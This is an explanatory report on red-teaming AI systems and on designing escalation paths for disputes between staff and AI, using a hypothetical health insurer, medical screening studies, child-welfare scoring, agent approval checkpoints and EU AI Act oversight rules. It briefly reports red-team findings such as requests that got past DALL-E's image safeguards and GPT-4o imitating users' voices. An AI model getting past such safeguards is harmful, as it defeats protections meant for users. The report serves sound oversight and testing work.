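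Software also makes mistakes when it grades the results. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time, and an automated judge correctly grades 80% of each system's answers. Because the judge tends to make different kinds of mistakes on each system, it reports failure rates of 60% and 46%. A company that trusted the judge would choose the second system even though it is no better. People should therefore check a sample of the grades separately for each system, and again after any major repair.

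*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends relying mainly on automated tests and reserving experts for the most complex or novel attacks. This is sensible for security faults, where it is usually obvious whether an attack has worked. It is less suitable for the insurer's main question, because even a routine claim may need clinical judgement. *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026) offers a better approach by dividing the work by activity into jobs for software, jobs for people using software, and jobs for people alone. At the insurer, software would rerun old claims, nurses would use it to generate new wordings, and only people would decide whether a refusal was wrong.

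#### Microsoft's lessons from 100 products

By early 2025, Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products. Testing so many entirely by hand was impractical, so the team built PyRIT, the automation software that RAMPART now runs on. The team drew eight lessons from this work, and most of them apply to companies that buy AI but don't build it.

| Microsoft's lesson | How the insurer can apply it |
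|---|---|
| Start from what the system can do and where people use it | Begin with wrongly refused care |
| Simple methods can break an AI system | Try untidy forms before sophisticated attacks |
| Red-teaming is not the same as benchmarking | Do not accept the supplier's score on a standard test as a substitute |
| Automation helps to cover more risks | Rerun thousands of old claims overnight |
| People remain crucial | Have nurses judge the refusals |
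| Harms to people are common but hard to measure | Record what a mistake would do to the patient, as well as counting it |
| AI adds new security risks and makes old ones worse | Test the ordinary software that opens scanned documents too |
| The work is never complete | Keep money for tests after each update |

The last lesson has held up well. Microsoft's red team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, 1.5 times as many as in 2024. Microsoft (2026) reports that twelve months of testing AI agents confirmed some of its predictions, disproved others and revealed failures it had not anticipated.

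### Whether findings change a release

Companies have acted on test findings in some documented cases. Outside testers found a type of request that got past the defences against sexual images in one of OpenAI's DALL-E image generators, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before releasing it. After testers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice, OpenAI added safeguards and built tests to detect any departure from the model's set voice. Microsoft added new detectors to MAI-Image-1 after a test with the filters switched on still produced some questionable pictures.

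Each of these findings led to better safeguards, but none stopped a product. The accounts also come from the companies themselves, which have more reason to publicise a fault they repaired than one they released anyway.

Testers commonly complain that they have too little time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One tester called the change "reckless". In July 2026 Axios reported that some testers said they were getting days instead of weeks.

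miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, has collected the periods that companies and testers disclosed for particular models:

| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | Access seven days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, on biological risks | Eight days |

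A week may be enough for a narrow question, but testers' access to the model also limits what they can do. Axios found that researchers often share one connection to a model, with a cap on how much they can use it. At 100 tries a day, a team would need six days to make the 598 tries that a one-in-200 fault requires, and any repair would come after that. Chan attributes these limits to companies giving access voluntarily, which means testers "have to stay on their good side". If a contract fixed the number of days and attempts in advance, testers would have less need to ask for favours.

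Starting red-teaming late has much the same effect as allowing too little time for it. Eleven of the practitioners in *Organization Matters* said red-teaming began only after the software was built, and four described cases where it began just before release. By then, a finding that calls the basic design into question is very hard to act on.

### Red-teaming as evidence of safety

Critics object that "red-teaming" is too loose a term to be informative. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) note in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that the field has not agreed on what an exercise should cover, how to organise it, or how to judge the results. The Chinese interviews support this criticism, as they describe very different work that might truthfully be reported as red-teaming. Contractors described it as simulating hackers, while an expert who tested a government chatbot worked from a list of four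 to five thousand sensitive words.

Majumdar and colleagues mainly criticise companies for testing models while neglecting the people and institutions around them. Red-teaming began with nineteenth-century Prussian war games and became a way to challenge an organisation's plans and assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues want it to cover an AI system's whole life, from the first proposal to retirement, starting with whether the problem needs AI at all. The criticism is largely right. The insurer's testers could find every form the system misreads and still not notice that claims staff earn a bonus for speed, which would give staff a reason to accept whatever the system recommends.

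The most serious criticism of red-teaming is that it reassures people without making anything safer. Majumdar and colleagues call it "performative" unless the company tracks, ranks and repairs the faults, then verifies the repairs. *Organization Matters* quotes an engineer at an e-commerce company who said the firm aimed to be the "second least" compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst. A company with that attitude could learn very little from red-teaming, even if it did it every year.

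Practitioners concede much of this. Ahmad and colleagues write that red-teaming is not a panacea, that its results go out of date as a system changes, and that it needs thresholds set by outsiders and some accountability for the risks it uncovers. Microsoft accepts that the most expensive safety failures usually begin with design mistakes that nobody questioned early enough, so it uses its Clarity software to question product teams about their plans before anyone writes code. But a tool for engineers is unlikely to influence the executives who set the deadline or the bonuses, and an ethics review board is better placed to challenge them.

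The best defence of red-teaming is the more modest one that it provides a kind of "existence proof", as Chouldechova and colleagues describe it. One genuine example of a wrongly refused claim proves that the fault exists, however rare it is, and the insurer can start repairing it immediately. A red team that finds nothing has shown much less, and the company should not use its report to advertise the system as "independently tested and safe".

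## Designing an escalation path for disagreements between staff and an AI system

Some faults get past any red team and turn up later, one case at a time, when an employee reads a recommendation and thinks it is wrong. Before launch, a company should decide what triggers escalation, whether staff judge a case before they see the AI's answer, what happens to the customer during the dispute, who decides and how quickly, what reasons people record, and who learns from the result.

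### Three working models

#### Arbitration in breast screening

In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this process with AI in place of the second reader. They used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, so the results did not affect anyone's care. One centre arbitrates only disagreements, while the other arbitrates every case where at least one reader wants a recall. In the study, a pair of readers looked at the images, then at the AI's marks and the first reader's notes, and agreed on a decision.

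*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI in a live service in Aberdeen. For each of 10,889 women, two people read the mammograms and settled any disagreement in the usual way, without seeing the AI's opinion. The software showed them that opinion only if they had decided against a recall and the AI favoured one. Two or three senior readers then reviewed the case. They reviewed 1,345 such cases and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer.

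#### Supervisor approval in Allegheny County

Since 2016, call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a model to help decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. The model scores reports from 1 to 20, and the score reflects how likely a judge is to order the child's removal from home within two years.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes two defaults. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" label instead of the number, and the software preselects an investigation. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the software preselects no investigation. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do so.

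An earlier version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool put more weight on high scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes a "mandatory screen-in" label for scores of 18 or more, which call screeners could override only with a supervisor's approval. Despite the word "mandatory", the label set a default and did not require anyone to investigate, as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) explains. Staff followed it 61% of the time between December 2016 and November 2018.

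The weakness of this design is that only disagreeing with the software takes effort. The county's 2024 account cites interviews indicating that some screeners felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) quotes the county's assurance that supervisors have "full discretion". That may well be true, but the person who took the call may still have less discretion.

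#### Approval points in Singapore's framework

AI agents act on their own, so a person may need to step in before an action happens. In its framework for agentic AI, IMDA, the Singaporean authority behind the multilingual red-teaming exercises, advises companies to require human approval at checkpoints such as high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions like payments, behaviour that is unusual for the agent, and anything the user has chosen to control. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. The person approves or rejects a simple action, but might edit the agent's plan for a complex one. For a high-risk action, the company can require a written justification for either decision.

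One of IMDA's examples is CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese company Tencent. It reads files without asking. A user's permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a particular command can be permanent for a project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can require fresh approval.

| | Breast screening with AI | Allegheny County | Singapore's framework |
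|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A disagreement, or at some centres any recall | A decision against the default for a very high or low score | A high-stakes, irreversible or unusual action |
| When people see the AI's output | After two people have decided (Aberdeen), or at arbitration (London) | Before they decide | With the request for approval |
| Until somebody decides | The woman waits for her result | The software's default stands | The agent does not act |
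| Who decides | Two or three experienced readers | The screener's supervisor | The user or a human supervisor |

Only the breast-screening model brings in people who have not yet taken a side. The hypothetical insurer needs something similar, because its claims supervisors are responsible for the department's speed and costs. Approval points work better when one person directs an agent and can refuse an action.

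### From trigger to feedback

#### What sends a case to an adjudicator

Disagreement is the obvious trigger for escalation, but the number of cases escalated depends on the exact rule and on whether the second reader is an AI. Warren and colleagues found that, with two human readers, the London centre that arbitrates only disagreements sent 3.9% of cases to arbitration, while the centre that arbitrates every recall sent 11.3%. With AI as the second reader, the rates rose to 9.4% and 13.8%. The two centres' final accuracy was still similar. This may be because readers suggest recalls more freely when they know arbitrators will check every one.

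Low confidence is a less reliable trigger. A system's confidence score helps only if its wrong answers tend to score lower than its right ones, which the insurer can check on old claims. Staff may also ignore middling scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that they paid attention to extremely high or low scores but disregarded those in between. The insurer sends low-confidence claims to an ordinary reviewer without a recommendation, since nobody has disagreed yet.

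The system can't handle some cases at all. The AI in the London study excluded 8.7% of women, some because they had implants, and these women would still need two human readers. A company that staffs as if the AI could handle every case will be short of people from the first day.

High stakes can justify a second look even when the reviewer and the AI agree. At the insurer, an adjudicator checks every refusal for a patient who lives alone and cannot eat or take medicines without help. If a patient, a relative or a visiting nurse complains, the claim also goes to an adjudicator, even if one has already decided it. In Aberdeen, four of the 11 extra cancers were in cases that had been through ordinary arbitration before the AI's opinion prompted another look. Complaints cannot be the main trigger, though, because many people who need home care are too ill to complain.

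#### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who see a recommendation first may never form their own view, which is how automation bias often begins. The insurer's red team found that 13 of 20 employees accepted a wrong refusal already on their screens. Aberdeen avoided the problem by hiding the AI's opinion until the two readers and any arbitrator had finished. In the county that *Better Together?* (2025) studied, a team of child-protection workers heard the whole report read aloud before one of them, usually the supervisor, looked up the algorithm's score.

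The insurer's software hides the AI's recommendation until the reviewer has entered a decision. If the two match, the claim closes without the second signature that the insurer used to require. Dropping that signature accounts for most of the time saved. If they differ, the claim goes to an adjudicator. The reviewer cannot quietly switch to the AI's answer, but can add a note admitting an obvious slip, so that the adjudicator needs only a minute.

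Having staff read claims properly costs money, because it takes longer than glancing at the AI's recommendation and clicking "agree". An insurer that wanted the largest possible saving would skip this step, but it would then lose its best measure of how often its staff and its AI really disagree.

Hiding the AI's answer from people later in the process can also be worthwhile. In Allegheny County, the investigator who visits the family never sees the score, so it cannot influence the findings. The insurer likewise hides the AI's answer from the nurses who re-examine 50 randomly chosen refusals each week.

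#### The holding decision

The right holding decision depends on what happens if nobody acts. IMDA advises companies to deny an agent's action by default when human supervisors are unreachable or no approval policy covers the action. This is sensible for a payment or a deletion, because denying it leaves everything as it was. In child protection, inaction may leave a child in danger, so Allegheny's default for the highest scores is to investigate. Inaction by a health insurer may likewise leave a patient without a nurse.

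The insurer's ethics review board has already required existing visits to continue during a dispute. For new claims, the insurer pays for any visit that falls due before the adjudicator decides. Suppose there are 300 disputes a day, one $80 visit falls due in each, and adjudicators refuse a fifth of the claims. The insurer would then spend $4,800 a day on visits it did not owe. It does not ask patients to repay this money, because some would turn the nurse away for fear of a bill.

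#### The adjudicator and the time limit

An adjudicator should know the subject at least as well as the reviewer and have nothing to gain from either answer. The 22 arbitrators in the London study had 3 to 36 years' experience reading mammograms. The panels in Aberdeen came from a pool of five senior readers with at least five years' experience.

Using more arbitrators reduces the work that AI saves. de Vries and colleagues calculated that AI, used in the main way they examined, could cut human readings by 31% with one arbitrator per case, 25% with two, and 19% with three. The insurer therefore uses one adjudicator for most claims. It uses two where a mistake could put the patient in hospital, and approves the care if they disagree.

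The adjudicator reads the claim before opening either opinion. Ideally, the software would also hide which opinion came from the AI. Warren and colleagues could not do this because the AI's marks appeared on the images. The insurer could show two typed opinions without names, but a note that "the daughter rang this morning" would reveal which one the reviewer wrote.

Adjudicators have four working hours to settle disputes about patients who are just out of hospital or live alone, and one working day to settle others. If time runs out, the insurer approves the claim for two weeks and the chief adjudicator takes over the dispute. A rule that treated silence as refusal would let the insurer save money by being slow. Because approval is the default, busy adjudicators might let hard cases lapse, so the ethics review board sees the number of lapsed cases every month.

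#### Reasons and feedback

If only people who disagree with the AI have to explain themselves, they will disagree less often. The insurer therefore asks for one sentence and a reason from a short list with every decision to refuse, and asks both sides for the same in every dispute. The adjudicator writes two or three sentences that a patient could understand.

Engineers can also use a good list of reasons to decide what to fix. In Aberdeen, senior readers decided against recalling 1,290 of the women the AI had flagged. In 53.6% of those cases, comparison with earlier mammograms showed no notable change. Another 30.2% had benign features in the area the AI had marked, and 7.0% had calcium in the blood vessels. The AI could not take earlier mammograms into account, so adding that ability was fairly clearly the most useful improvement.

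The insurer sends the system's owner a weekly count of disputes by reason, document type and result. If ten disputes in a week have the same cause, the red team investigates, and a cause that affects patients' care also goes to the ethics review board. Reviewers learn how adjudicators decided their cases, because otherwise they may feel, as some Allegheny screeners did, that the organisation discounts their feedback. Engineers should be careful about retraining the model on disputed claims alone, because these claims are unusual and the model might get worse at ordinary ones.

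### Which side is probably right

Suppose every case has a yes-or-no answer, the AI is right 90% of the time and the reviewer 80%, and a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely.

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% |
| AI wrong | 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% | 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% |

The AI and the reviewer disagree when exactly one of them is right, which happens in 18% + 8% = 26% of cases. The AI is right in 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or 69%, of these disagreements. A company that had to back the same side every time should therefore back the AI, but it would then be right in 90% of all cases, the same as if it had never asked the reviewer.

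An adjudicator improves on this only if they are right in more than 69% of disputes. Being right in 85% would raise overall accuracy to 94%. That is difficult because disputed cases are usually harder than average, and an adjudicator who is right 85% of the time on ordinary cases may do much worse on these.

#### Shared errors

The reviewer and the AI often work from the same bad scan, so they can make the same errors. Suppose they are both wrong in 8% of cases instead of 2%, while each is right as often as before. They now disagree in only 14% of cases, and the AI is right in 86% of those disagreements (12 of every 14). Shared errors therefore strengthen the case for backing the more accurate side.

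They also make the reviewer and the AI agree on the wrong answer four times as often, and no escalation path can catch these errors because nobody escalates a case on which everyone agrees. The only remedy is to check some agreed cases at random, as the insurer's nurses do with refusals.

#### Private information

The tie-break changes completely if the reviewer knows something the AI does not, for example because a relative has phoned to say the patient fell last night. If the reviewer is right 95% of the time in such cases and the AI 60%, the AI will be right in only 7% of disagreements.

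Such gaps are common. The model in *Better Together?* could not use the text of incoming reports because the county did not upload it to the state's servers, but the workers heard the reports in full. However, people can also claim private information too easily. Wildeman found that caseworkers attributed their disagreements with the algorithm to its emphasis on past records and its lack of context. Someone who merely dislikes a score can also say that the algorithm lacks context. The insurer therefore asks reviewers to name the fact they relied on and its source, so the adjudicator can check it.

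Information that only the staff have can also mislead them. In the London study, arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or developed it later. About three quarters of these women had earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyse, compared with about half of all cases that went to arbitration with the AI. Some arbitrators may have been too reassured by an image that had not changed.

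#### Unequal costs

Adjudicators also need to consider which mistake would do more harm. Even if the AI recommends refusing a claim and has a 69% chance of being right, approving the claim is the better choice when a wrong refusal would do more than 2.25 times as much harm as a wrong approval (0.69 ÷ 0.31, or exactly 0.18 ÷ 0.08).

The 69% is also an average over two kinds of dispute, which can be very different. In the insurer's original test, the system recommended refusing 600 claims from patients who had not recently left hospital. It was right on 572 and wrong on 28. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time on any claim would correctly dispute about 27 of the 28 and mistakenly dispute about 29 of the 572. So although the system is right in 95% of these refusals, it is right in only about half of the disputed ones. Since a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval, the adjudicator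 should approve the care unless the file contains a clear reason not to.

Disputes in the other direction, where the system recommends approval and the reviewer would refuse, are far more common. The system recommended approving 9,200 of the 10,000 claims in the test, 96 of them wrongly. The same reviewer would want to refuse 91 of those 96, but also 455 of the 9,104 that deserved approval. The system would be right in 455 of these 546 disputes, or five in six.

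Although both results favour approval, approving every disputed claim without employing adjudicators would cost the insurer about $90,000 a day, much more than adjudicators earn. About 60 of those claims a day should be refused, at a cost of $1,500 each. Some staff might also stop recording their doubts if they learned that any dispute led to approval.

### How many adjudicators the insurer needs

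Together, the two kinds of dispute account for about 600 in 10,000 claims, or 6%. At 5,000 claims a day, that is 300 disputes. If each takes 12 minutes, adjudicators have 60 hours of work a day.

An adjudicator on an eight-hour shift has about six hours for cases after breaks, meetings and training. Ten adjudicators could do 60 hours of work only if they were never idle, and they would have no spare time to clear the backlog from a busy day. The insurer therefore plans to fill 80% of their time:

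60 ÷ (6 × 0.8) = 12.5, which rounds up to 13 adjudicators.

If Mondays bring a quarter more disputes, these will take 75 hours of work, which 13 people can just manage in their combined 78 hours. The spare time on other days covers complaints, high-stakes checks and cases that need two adjudicators. All 13 have to be at work, so if holidays, illness and longer courses take up 15% of working days, the insurer must employ 16.

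#### How far to trust the 6% and the 12 minutes

Both figures are guesses until the system is running. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* compared AI with human readers of eye photographs. The AI and human readers disagreed on 1.8% to 2.3% of images for diabetic eye disease, but on 6.8% to 11.2% for age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision. For a blocked vein in the retina, they disagreed on 7.3% of images, while pairs of human readers disagreed on no more than 0.3%. A company therefore cannot predict the number of disputes from how often its own staff disagree.

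*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that simulations based on old cases may underestimate the arbitration load, and that real data on disagreements between AI and people are scarce. If its rate turned out to be 9%, the insurer would need 19 adjudicators working each day.

Estimates of the time per case differ even more. Warren and colleagues assumed that an arbitration takes about five times as long as an ordinary reading. In Aberdeen, a researcher timed the extra reviews with a stopwatch, and 63% took no more than 30 seconds, about half the time of a normal reading. This is partly because the Aberdeen panels reviewed cases that people had already cleared, and could dismiss many of them at a glance. The insurer would need 21 adjudicators if each dispute took 20 minutes, so it should time its first few hundred.

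There can also be enough staff hours in total but too few people qualified to settle disagreements. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimated that using AI as a second reader would cut readers' total time by 32.1% but increase arbitration readings by 60.3%. Some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate, so they could end up with idle radiographers and overworked arbitrators. At the insurer, most adjudicators are experienced home-care nurses, who are probably harder to hire than claims reviewers.

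#### Training, seniority and output targets

Arbitrators in the London study watched a ten-minute video about the AI and worked through 100 cases that showed its decision and the true answer. They also practised the whole procedure in a pilot with 28 cases. The insurer's adjudicators study 100 old claims with known answers. Half contain mistakes by the system, so that trainees see many kinds. The trainer tells them that the real error rate is under 2%, because otherwise the course would teach them to distrust a system that is usually right.

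Adjudicators need enough seniority to overrule a reviewer, the AI and a claims manager who wants a quick decision. The insurer requires them to have at least five years' experience in home care or claims, and they report to the chief medical officer instead of the claims department. A supervisor who has already advised on a claim cannot adjudicate it.

The adjudicators have no daily quota and no target for the share of claims they refuse, and their pay doesn't depend on how many claims they decide or what share they refuse. In Aberdeen, senior readers recalled 0.8% of the women whose cases took up to 30 seconds and 31.3% of those whose cases took two to five minutes. Difficult cases take more time anyway, so spending longer did not cause the recalls. But a strict time limit per case would have put the most pressure on the cases where a second look was most likely to matter. If its queue grows,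 the insurer should hire more adjudicators or narrow the triggers.

Managers still need a way to notice careless work. IMDA suggests tracking how often people override an agent and how long they take, because a low override rate or a quick response may mean they are approving everything. Both measures are ambiguous, because an excellent system also produces few overrides, and the quick decisions in Aberdeen were nearly all against the AI. A better test is to slip a few old claims with known answers into the queue each week and see how people decide them. The insurer also gives one dispute in 20 to another adjudicator, who doesn't know that a colleague has already decided it. There is now a fair amount of evidence on the separate question of how overrides affect the quality of decisions.

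### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will turn some of these choices into legal duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider may build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to put in place.

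The people assigned to oversight must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

The article therefore guarantees that somebody can disagree with the AI, but it does not require an adjudicator, a holding decision or a time limit. A company could comply and still let a supervisor reverse every override. The stop button also provides only the technical means to stop the system. An employee who needs three signatures before pressing it does not have stop authority in the sense used here.

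#### The two-person check

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This escalation rule also settles what happens while a disagreement is unresolved, because the deployer does not act on the match if either person disagrees.

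Under the Act's explanatory note on this rule, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may work for different organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The requirement that they confirm a match separately is therefore important. If each person would wrongly confirm one false match in ten, both would confirm only one in 100 when working independently, but 5.5 in 100 if the second person copied the first person's answer half the time. Requiring two confirmations also means missing more true matches. If each person recognises nine true matches in ten, working independently they will both confirm only 81 in 100.

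The check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception matters because a false match in those settings can lead to arrest or deportation.

#### When it applies

Article 14 does not yet apply. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley, the regulation was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later.

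According to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, the new timetable requires stand-alone high-risk systems, listed in Annex III of the Act, to comply from 2 December 2027 and gives those covered by EU product-safety law until 2 August 2028. Biometric identification is in Annex III, so the two-person check starts on the earlier date. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one aim of the delay was to have technical standards and guidelines ready before the rules applied.

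Even in Europe, the insurer's claims system might fall outside Article 14. Annex III includes AI that assesses risk and sets prices for health insurance, but it does not specifically mention private insurers' decisions on claims. A European insurer would need legal advice on this before December 2027, and would be unwise to delay appointing adjudicators while it waits.

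## What happens when people can overrule an AI system

An escalation path helps only if staff use it on the cases the AI system got wrong. Researchers have studied whether staff do this in child protection, medicine and many laboratory tasks. The results vary widely, partly because some reviewers have their own information and others have little besides the AI's answer. All the insurer's figures are again invented.

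### Whether people notice the mistakes

Some of the best evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County's tool for scoring reports of child abuse or neglect. After the tool's launch in August 2016, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores they saw with those the tool should have produced, using 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

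Screeners often noticed when a score was too low. Among reports that showed a score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the others. The investigators, who never see the score, then offered services to more than half of the families in the first group and 15% in the second. This suggests the screeners were correcting real errors.

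Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled "mandatory" and 57% of those given the label by mistake. Some of the mislabelled reports may have deserved a visit anyway, since staff investigated about 45% of reports overall. But overriding the label also required a supervisor's approval, while investigating a report with a low score did not.

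Unlike many reviewers, the screeners could look up the correct records themselves and had learned the job before the tool existed. It is uncertain whether people hired later would do as well. Many of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, and nobody assigned the errors at random, so the study is weaker evidence than an experiment.

Experiments on medical images are more worrying. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, breaks down the results by the radiologists' level of experience. In a smaller study from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*,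 nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some of the AI's alerts marked harmless features as possible aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel).

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: AI right, then AI wrong | Scans with a false alert rated unremarkable: without AI, then with it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7%, then 19.8% | 63.3%, then 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3%, then 24.8% | 60.0%, then 46.7% |
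| High | 82.3%, then 45.5% | 63.3%, then 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that the AI got wrong. The aneurysm study's reassuring result for senior readers rests on only 30 readings. The mammography figures may not apply directly to hospitals, because few hospitals would buy a system that was wrong 30% of the time. Rarer errors could make readers trust the system more and check it less, so the effect in practice might be smaller or larger.

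The difference from Allegheny is probably mostly due to the information available. A radiologist looking at a doubtful shadow can check the AI's suggestion against little except the same image, while a screener has the phone call and the family's records. An insurer's staff will therefore probably catch more errors when they read the discharge letter or talk to the visiting nurse than when they read only the AI's summary.

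### Whether people and AI do better together

People who overrule an AI system can lose the benefit of catching its errors if they also overturn correct answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two combined. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23). Combining them improved results when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

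Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find, read and analyse new studies of generative AI. By 26 October 2026 it covered 420 papers with 1,955 measured effects. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35).

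A company that relies on staff alone can therefore expect AI to help them, but adding a reviewer to an AI that could decide alone may reduce accuracy. These results are averages over very different tasks, including writing and design, and few of the experiments resemble a claims department. An average score also gives every error the same weight, so review may be worthwhile even if it lowers overall accuracy, as long as the few mistakes people catch are the ones that would put a patient in hospital.

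In the update, combinations of people and AI performed better when each handled different parts of a task than when they did not divide the work. People also gained more when the AI gave explanations. Both findings are exploratory, because studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and the authors checked only 30 at each stage.

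#### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the strongest trial of a task divided between people and AI, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women in Sweden's public screening programme to AI-supported or ordinary reading of their mammograms. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent mammograms with low or intermediate risk to one radiologist and those with high risk to two, and also showed the radiologists its findings.

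*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, summarises the trial's results. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%. False positives did not rise significantly. In the latest results, interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, were 12% less common with AI, though the difference could be due to chance. The trial aimed only to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, and it succeeded. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, while specificity, the share of healthy women it correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

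The MASAI results show that a hospital can give people less to read and still find more cancer, if the AI directs their attention to the right images. MASAI tested a whole procedure, so the results do not show whether the radiologists' overrides helped. Overrides had mixed results in the two British screening studies. Senior readers in Aberdeen found extra cancers when the AI prompted them, while arbitrators in London sometimes overruled the AI when it was right.

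### Green's case against human-oversight rules

Many laws let governments use algorithms only if a person supervises the decision. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that legislators have seldom checked whether people can do this job. If they can't, Green argues, the rule makes a faulty system look acceptable when officials might otherwise have rejected it, and it shifts the blame for mistakes from the people who bought and built the system to the employee who was supposed to catch them.

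In the insurer's red-team exercise, for example, 13 of 20 employees accepted a wrong refusal. If the insurer had launched the system anyway and disciplined employees who made the same mistake, it would have been punishing them for a failure it had already measured.

Before an institution adopts an algorithm, Green wants it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a say. A private company is unlikely to hold a public vote on its software, but its ethics review board can demand the same evidence. The test of the insurer's system on 10,000 old claims measured only the system's errors. Before allowing refusals, the board should also ask how many of those errors the insurer's reviewers catch at normal working speed.

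The best reply to Green is that removing human judgment has drawbacks too. If Allegheny's software had made the decisions, nobody would have corrected the wrong scores, and similar faults can occur in any system. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* concludes that designers should help people find and correct such mistakes. This supports selective overrides by people with time, experience and their own sources of information, but not requiring a hurried employee to sign every decision, which is the arrangement Green criticises most convincingly.

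### Three insurers in court

Three large American health insurers are defending lawsuits over software used in claims decisions. The plaintiffs in each case say human review was missing or meaningless. No court has yet decided whether they are right.

#### UnitedHealth

The suit against UnitedHealth began in November 2023 and concerns nH Predict, a program from its subsidiary naviHealth. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that the program compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care they should need. The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke a leg and an ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. The family then paid for nearly a year of care, until Lokken died.

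UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claims decisions. The surviving legal claims are that UnitedHealth broke this promise and its duty of good faith by using AI instead. UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide coverage. A spokesperson for its Optum division told Becker's that the tool is a guide for telling families and care providers what help a patient may need (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

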